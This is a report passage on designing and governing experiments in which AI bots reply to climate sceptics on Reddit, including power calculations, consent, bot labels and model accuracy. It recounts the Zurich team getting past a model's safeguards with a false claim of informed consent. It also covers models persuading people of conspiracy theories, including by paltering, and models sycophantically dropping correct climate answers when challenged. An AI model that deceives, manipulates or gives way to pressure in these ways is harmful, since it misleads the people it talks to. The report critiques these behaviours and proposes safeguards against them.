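Much of the variation in people's answers exists before the experiment. Surveying people beforehand as well as afterwards lets researchers subtract that variation and use a considerably smaller sample. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The last column assumes *r* = 0.8.

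| Effect | Comparable result | People per group, one survey | People per group, two surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open conversation about basic income | 120 | 44 |
| 0.1 SD | A small persuasion effect | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 13,600 | 4,900 |

Velez and colleagues could detect an effect as small as 0.034 SD with 2,566 respondents, largely because they had measured the respondents' views on basic income repeatedly before the hidden arguments began.

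If the researchers in the 2023 Reddit study had split their 57 sceptics into two groups and surveyed them once, they could have reliably detected only effects of at least 0.74 SD, about twice the effect of the open conversation. They would have missed an effect of 0.36 SD nearly three times out of four.

A larger version of the same study would soon run out of sceptics. It would need two groups of 13,600, or 27,200 people in total, about twice the number who had ever commented in r/climateskeptics when Oswald and Bright collected their data. Even to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, the researchers would need 3,140 completed surveys, which would mean approaching 15,700 users if one in five answered.

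### A test that could answer the question

A better experiment would begin with the survey and bring in the bot later. Researchers could recruit sceptics who post about climate on Reddit, ask for their usernames, and include the climate questions in a long questionnaire on many subjects. A program would then watch for each person's next sceptical post and decide at random whether to reply. One day and one month later, a survey company would send another general questionnaire that did not mention the bot. Because the survey is separate from the replies, people are less likely to answer to please or spite the bot, and the survey also covers those who read the reply but didn't respond to it.

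With two surveys and a fifth of participants expected to drop out, about 1,400 sceptics would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. In the middle case above, the initial effect is 0.7 × 0.14, or just under 0.1 SD, so the experiment would have a good chance of detecting it after a day. It would probably miss the 0.035 SD effect remaining after a month.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, even though they did not need people who argue about climate online. Researchers would probably have to recruit from several forums for many months.

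**What people post cannot replace the survey.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which language models asked people to support real petitions. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation is still possible (the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5), so this is weak evidence that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated, but a good reason to measure both.

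In the same experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A sceptic might therefore become less sure of his view but keep posting as before.

**If the outcome is belief, random assignment should be by user.** Regulars take part in many discussions. If whole discussions were assigned instead and the bot replied in half of them, someone who joined ten would have about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding it (0.5^10), and there would soon be almost no control group. Assigning discussions is simpler, though, and works well for comparing tone or reply rates, which are measured per discussion.

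Assignment by user doesn't remove this *spillover* entirely. A sceptic in the control group can still read the bot's reply to the man with the ski-resort photo. Suppose replies move the people who receive them by 0.1 SD, and reading other people's replies moves the control group by 0.03 SD. The measured effect is then 0.07 SD, and a study with one survey needs 3,200 people per group instead of 1,570. To limit spillover, researchers should have the bot answer only a small share of the posts in any one forum. They should also record which control users commented near its replies.

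**Dropouts can create an effect out of nothing.** Suppose that both groups average 30 on a 100-point scale of belief in human-caused warming, with an SD of 25, and that the replies change nobody's mind. They do, however, annoy the most sceptical tenth of the treated group, whose average is 10, and these people ignore the second survey. The average of those who remain is

(30 − 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.9 = 32.2.

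This looks like an effect of 0.09 SD, almost exactly what the researchers hoped to find. They would need to compare dropout rates between the groups and recalculate the result under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did. The basic income experiment is reassuring because 81% of each group answered the final survey, but its participants had used the chatbot for months and earned $10 for answering. Users the bot didn't reach because moderators had banned it should stay in the treated group (an intention-to-treat analysis).

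Measuring the effect on silent readers requires a different tool. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of running experiments on social media. Posting from ordinary accounts on a closed platform such as Reddit scores well for realism but poorly for control, because researchers can't decide who sees a post and usually can't tell who did. A browser extension gives them more control. Sceptics who agreed to install one could browse the forum as usual while it hid the bot's replies, and all responses to those replies, from a random half of them. Comparing the two groups' beliefs could then show how reading such an exchange affects people who never join in, although people willing to install an extension may be unusual.

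Open platforms such as Bluesky, a social network similar to X, go further by letting outsiders build apps, feeds and moderation tools for the live network. Researchers could use these to control which replies each participant sees and to record what appeared on the screen, without needing the company's cooperation. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that earlier methods lacked this mix of realism and independence. For a climate experiment, it would help only if enough sceptics used the platform or agreed to move there for the study. Those who moved would no longer be arguing in their own forum.

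## Consent, bot labels, accuracy and misuse

An experiment large enough to measure belief change would show AI-written replies to thousands of people who had not asked for them. Researchers on Reddit have so far labelled their bots discreetly, concealed the AI altogether, or asked for permission first. Reddit now requires labels, but these may not make the replies much less persuasive. In one direct test, knowing they were talking to an AI made little difference to how much people changed their minds. A greater danger is that the same kind of conversation can also strengthen false beliefs.

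### Who agreed to what

Zhong and colleagues call their approach a middle ground. They wanted to build trust with people who distrust scientists, so they decided against full deception. But the bots were labelled only in their profiles, and the researchers concede that some users may not have realised they were part of a study.

That concession is too mild, because the team also used GPT-4 to vary the wording so that users would feel, as much as possible, that they were talking to a real forum member rather than an automated account. A bot label in the profile does little good if the replies encourage people to think the account is human.

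Both forums' rules allowed bots, but the researchers do not report asking the moderators for permission, and they do not say whether the profiles named the sponsor. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the study and employed one of the researchers. Users who suspect powerful institutions of managing the climate debate would surely have wanted to know about Google's involvement.

Before starting their experiment, Foote and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and four moderators were interested. Three of the four ran several forums and put the proposal to more than one team, so seven subreddits took part. The researchers discussed the risks with the moderators, obtained approval from their university's ethics board, and started a conversation only with users who had agreed to one.

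| | Zhong and colleagues | Zurich team | Foote and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did users know an AI was involved? | Only if they opened the profile | No | Yes |
| Did moderators agree beforehand? | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Did users agree to take part? | No | No | Yes |

Asking for consent leaves few participants. About 7% of the moderators approached showed interest, and 12% of the users invited accepted. If all forums were the same size, requiring both kinds of consent would leave about 0.8% of users (0.07 × 0.12), and those users would probably be more cooperative than most. The moderators of a sceptic forum have even less reason to agree, so strictly requiring their permission might well end this kind of research in the forums where it matters most.

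Researchers can get consent from the sceptics themselves by recruiting them through a survey, as the test proposed in the previous section would, and asking at the start whether automated accounts may reply to their posts on various subjects. They can wait until they explain the study at the end to say that climate is the subject of interest. Other people who read the replies will still not have consented, so each reply needs its own label.

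### The Zurich experiment and its critics

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed the Zurich team's secret experiment, which had broken their rule against undisclosed AI text. They complained to the University of Zurich and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and a ban on publication disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

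The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the importance of the subject justified breaking the rule. They also said one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. Munger finds this hard to take seriously, because one comment that passed the review was written as if by a male survivor of rape.

Munger also quotes the team's plan, which allowed a researcher to check a comment "shortly after" it appeared, when users might already have read it. The review protected users but also helped hide the use of AI, because researchers would delete any comment that mentioned its AI origin and drop the post from the results.

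Worse, the researchers' instructions to the model that inferred users' personal traits said that these users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none had. Munger believes they wrote this to get around the model's built-in ethical guidelines. If so, one false sentence was enough to disable a safeguard, and anyone with worse intentions could write the same thing.

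Munger has run online field experiments for nearly a decade and does not object to them in general. He thinks that leaving a control group alone is almost always acceptable, and that collecting the data raises no problems beyond those of ordinary observational research. He therefore considers an experiment ethical if the researchers expect what they do to people to have good consequences. By this test, researchers could post a truthful, polite reply about sea level without anyone's consent, but not a reply that describes an invented trauma.

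The test is too lenient on its own because it relies on the experimenters' expectations, and Munger acknowledges that the Zurich team would probably have agreed with it. His stronger objection is that the users of r/ChangeMyView had built a place for good-faith argument between people. The experiment gave them reason to doubt whether they were talking to people, which was a harm even if every comment was true and kind.

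Discovery would do a different kind of damage in a sceptic forum, where many regulars already believe that climate scientists deceive the public. Researchers caught posing as fellow sceptics would give them a real example.

Disclosing the use of AI makes only some research impossible. Researchers have to conceal the AI to measure how well undisclosed AI persuades people, but they can test whether a counterargument about glaciers changes a sceptic's mind without concealing it.

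### Reddit's rules since March 2026

Reddit's rules now clearly prohibit concealed bots. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a labelling system in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Since 31 March, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an "App" label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Unlabelled bots that Reddit detects face restrictions and possible bans, Social Media Today reports.

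The label's position matters because readers see a username beside every reply. Help Net Security says the label appears on the account's profile, as it did for the climate bots of 2023, while Social Media Today says it is part of the username. Experimenters can avoid the issue by also stating in the reply that a bot wrote it.

Reddit has also updated its Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with normal use of the site. The word "app" now covers any account that no human operates, including bots and AI agents, and all apps must register and identify themselves. Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, researchers need explicit approval before they collect data through the site's API, and may not disguise how or why they collect it. The policy also restricts multiple accounts, so five bot accounts like those used in 2023 might no longer be allowed.

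These rules leave a gap because Reddit's policies still permit people to write posts and comments with AI, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Someone who copies a counterargument from a chatbot and posts it by hand may need no label unless the forum's own rules require one. Whether an account like those in the Zurich experiment would count as automated today could depend on whether a person or software posted its comments. The distinction matters little to readers, so researchers should label the text in either case.

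### Does a label weaken the argument?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject. Everyone had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". They also randomly varied whether the model imitated a human conversational style.

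Belief fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

The study can't rule out that the label modestly weakened the effect, though. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of belief extends about 2.4 points either way. The interval for the difference between the two labels should be about as wide, since both comparisons split the same people roughly in half. The average drop was about 7.6 points, so the study could easily have missed a label that removed a fifth of the effect. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written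 corrections persuaded people more when they carried a human expert's name, and a meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for either source.

A forum differs from this experiment in two ways. On a forum, the alternative to a bot is usually an anonymous stranger, who has less authority than an expert. The experiment's participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a Reddit user who sees a bot label can scroll past. The label could therefore reduce how many people read a reply, even if it doesn't affect those who do.

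Suspicion of political bias probably reduces an AI's persuasiveness more than the knowledge that a machine is writing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version of this message also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

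Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% after the strongest one.

The warning may have removed more than 28% of the conversation's effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people because they held a misconception and had no group without a conversation, so regression to the mean probably produced part of the 1.20-point change without a warning. If it produced 0.3 points in each group, the conversation produced only 0.90 points without a warning. The warning would then have removed 38% of the effect (0.34 ÷ 0.90), and most of it would still remain.

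People who were warned wrote and argued more instead of withdrawing, much like the sceptics who answered the climate bots. A lively exchange can therefore be a sign that people already doubt the bot's credibility.

Another group read that AI models can be biased in general and that developers try to correct this. They changed their minds significantly more than those who read that the bias was against their own party. Being open about a model's flaws therefore seems safer than letting people conclude that it favours their opponents.

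Nobody has repeated this with climate sceptics, but many of them would presumably suspect bias without any warning. If that suspicion cut the effect of a counterargument by 28%, from 0.1 to 0.072 SD, a test with one survey would need about 3,000 people per group instead of 1,570. Naming the sponsor could strengthen the suspicion. A researcher could measure this without deceiving anyone by labelling every reply as automated and randomly varying how much information the label gives about who runs and funds the account.

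### The same method can mislead

The same abilities that make a language model useful against climate denial could also make it useful for spreading denial. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue either for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

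| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truthful arguments were not consistently more persuasive than misleading ones, but they produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and found the model less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

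When researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, to promote the theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this use, though results from the other three models show that not every developer had done so. Newer versions may be more or less resistant.

**How the accuracy instruction worked.** Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its power to debunk them almost intact. Two things happened. In 14.8% of conversations the model did not promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest it tried, but kept only 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

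average change = 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.3 points,

close to the published 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's non-compliance. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about half of it.

Fact-checking can miss arguments that mislead with true claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model instructed to be accurate still raised belief by about 5 points. It did this by selecting true facts that suggest a false conclusion, a technique called *paltering*. A climate bot could state that carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04% of the air, that plants need it, and that the climate changed long before there were factories. All three statements are true, but a reader could easily conclude from them that emissions are harmless.

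Some of the results are encouraging. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after their conversation. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, but arguments for it had little effect on what they would share. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say publicly because spreading a falsehood can harm their reputation.

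That protection may be missing in a sceptic forum, where posts against climate science earn approval. Users there would also vote up replies from a bot promoting denial, and moderators would have less reason to ban it. Its operator would presumably leave out the bot label and the instruction to be accurate. No one would correct its claims, except perhaps a supporter of climate science.

Costello and colleagues chose undecided people for their experiment. Regulars of r/climateskeptics already have little belief in climate science, so a denial bot would probably do more harm among undecided readers of a large general forum. The participants had also agreed to the conversations, which were private. An unrequested reply promoting denial should be much less persuasive, for the same reasons as an unrequested reply opposing it.

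### How accurate models are on climate

An AI-written reply can be wrong even when it is meant to be truthful. UNESCO and University College London presented a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the UN climate conference in Antalya on 16 November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions correctly, but were right only 71% to 77% of the time when deciding whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

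A forum bot has to do both. It must judge whether a study supports its point before linking to it, and at those rates it would misjudge about one study in four. Replies about policy would be riskier. Models averaged 33.8% when asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, which is no better than guessing among the three options.

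*CLINB* (2025), a test by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, points to the same weakness, using questions from real users and marking criteria from climate scientists. The best models often showed PhD-level understanding and beat answers that experts had prepared with help from weaker models, but the models failed to support their own answers properly with evidence. Sceptics ask for evidence more than anything else, so the links in a reply deserve closer checking than the prose.

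In another part of the UNESCO study, researchers challenged models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement and later with claimed expertise and invented evidence. All 15 models tested abandoned correct answers, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

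About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first objection. If those changes account for the same share of the lost accuracy, a model that starts at 90% drops to about 64% after one objection and 57% after several. This is a serious problem for the most obvious improvement on the 2023 bots, which is to let them respond to replies. If the man with the ski-resort photo replies that half the weather stations are next to airports, a bot that tends to agree with users might concede that the temperature record is worthless.

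A bot with firm instructions should do better than these figures suggest. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o almost always argued against a conspiracy theory when told to, and it was mostly accurate. But even when it was instructed to be accurate, 4.0% of its checkable claims were false. It made about 12 such claims per conversation, so roughly one false claim appeared every two conversations. Another AI model did the fact-checking and will have made some mistakes, but regulars of a sceptic forum would need to find only one real error to dismiss everything else.

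Accuracy also depends on language. Global Issues reports an average accuracy of 88.6% in English, with similar results in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A bot that works well in an American forum would need a separate check before being used in Pakistan or Kenya.

### What to disclose, check and stop for

Every reply should state that a bot wrote it and link to a page that lists the operator, the funder, the purpose, how users' answers will be used and how to opt out. Researchers also need approval from an ethics board and from Reddit, and they should ask the forum's moderators even if they expect a refusal. The bot should not invent personal experience, whether or not its account is labelled.

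Someone with knowledge of climate science should read each reply and open every link before it is posted. They should check whether each sentence is true and what a reader would conclude from the whole reply. Follow-ups need the same check, because a sceptic's objections can push the model's output towards agreement. A team posting 62 replies can check all of them, but one posting thousands would have to rely on samples. Even if 300 sampled replies contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since a sample that size would be error-free roughly 5% of the time at that rate (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

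If the bot posts a false claim, the operator should correct it publicly beneath the original reply and pause the bot until the cause is clear. The bot should not contact a user again, even from another account, once they have asked it to stop. If moderators ban the bot, the operator should end the deployment in that forum. Appealing against a ban, as Zhong and colleagues did, is reasonable, but operators should not deploy their remaining accounts while an appeal is pending.

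An experiment that surveys beliefs should also stop if the replies seem to be making people more sceptical. The researchers should decide in advance when to check the results and how large a shift would end the study. Preferably, someone outside the team would decide whether to stop.
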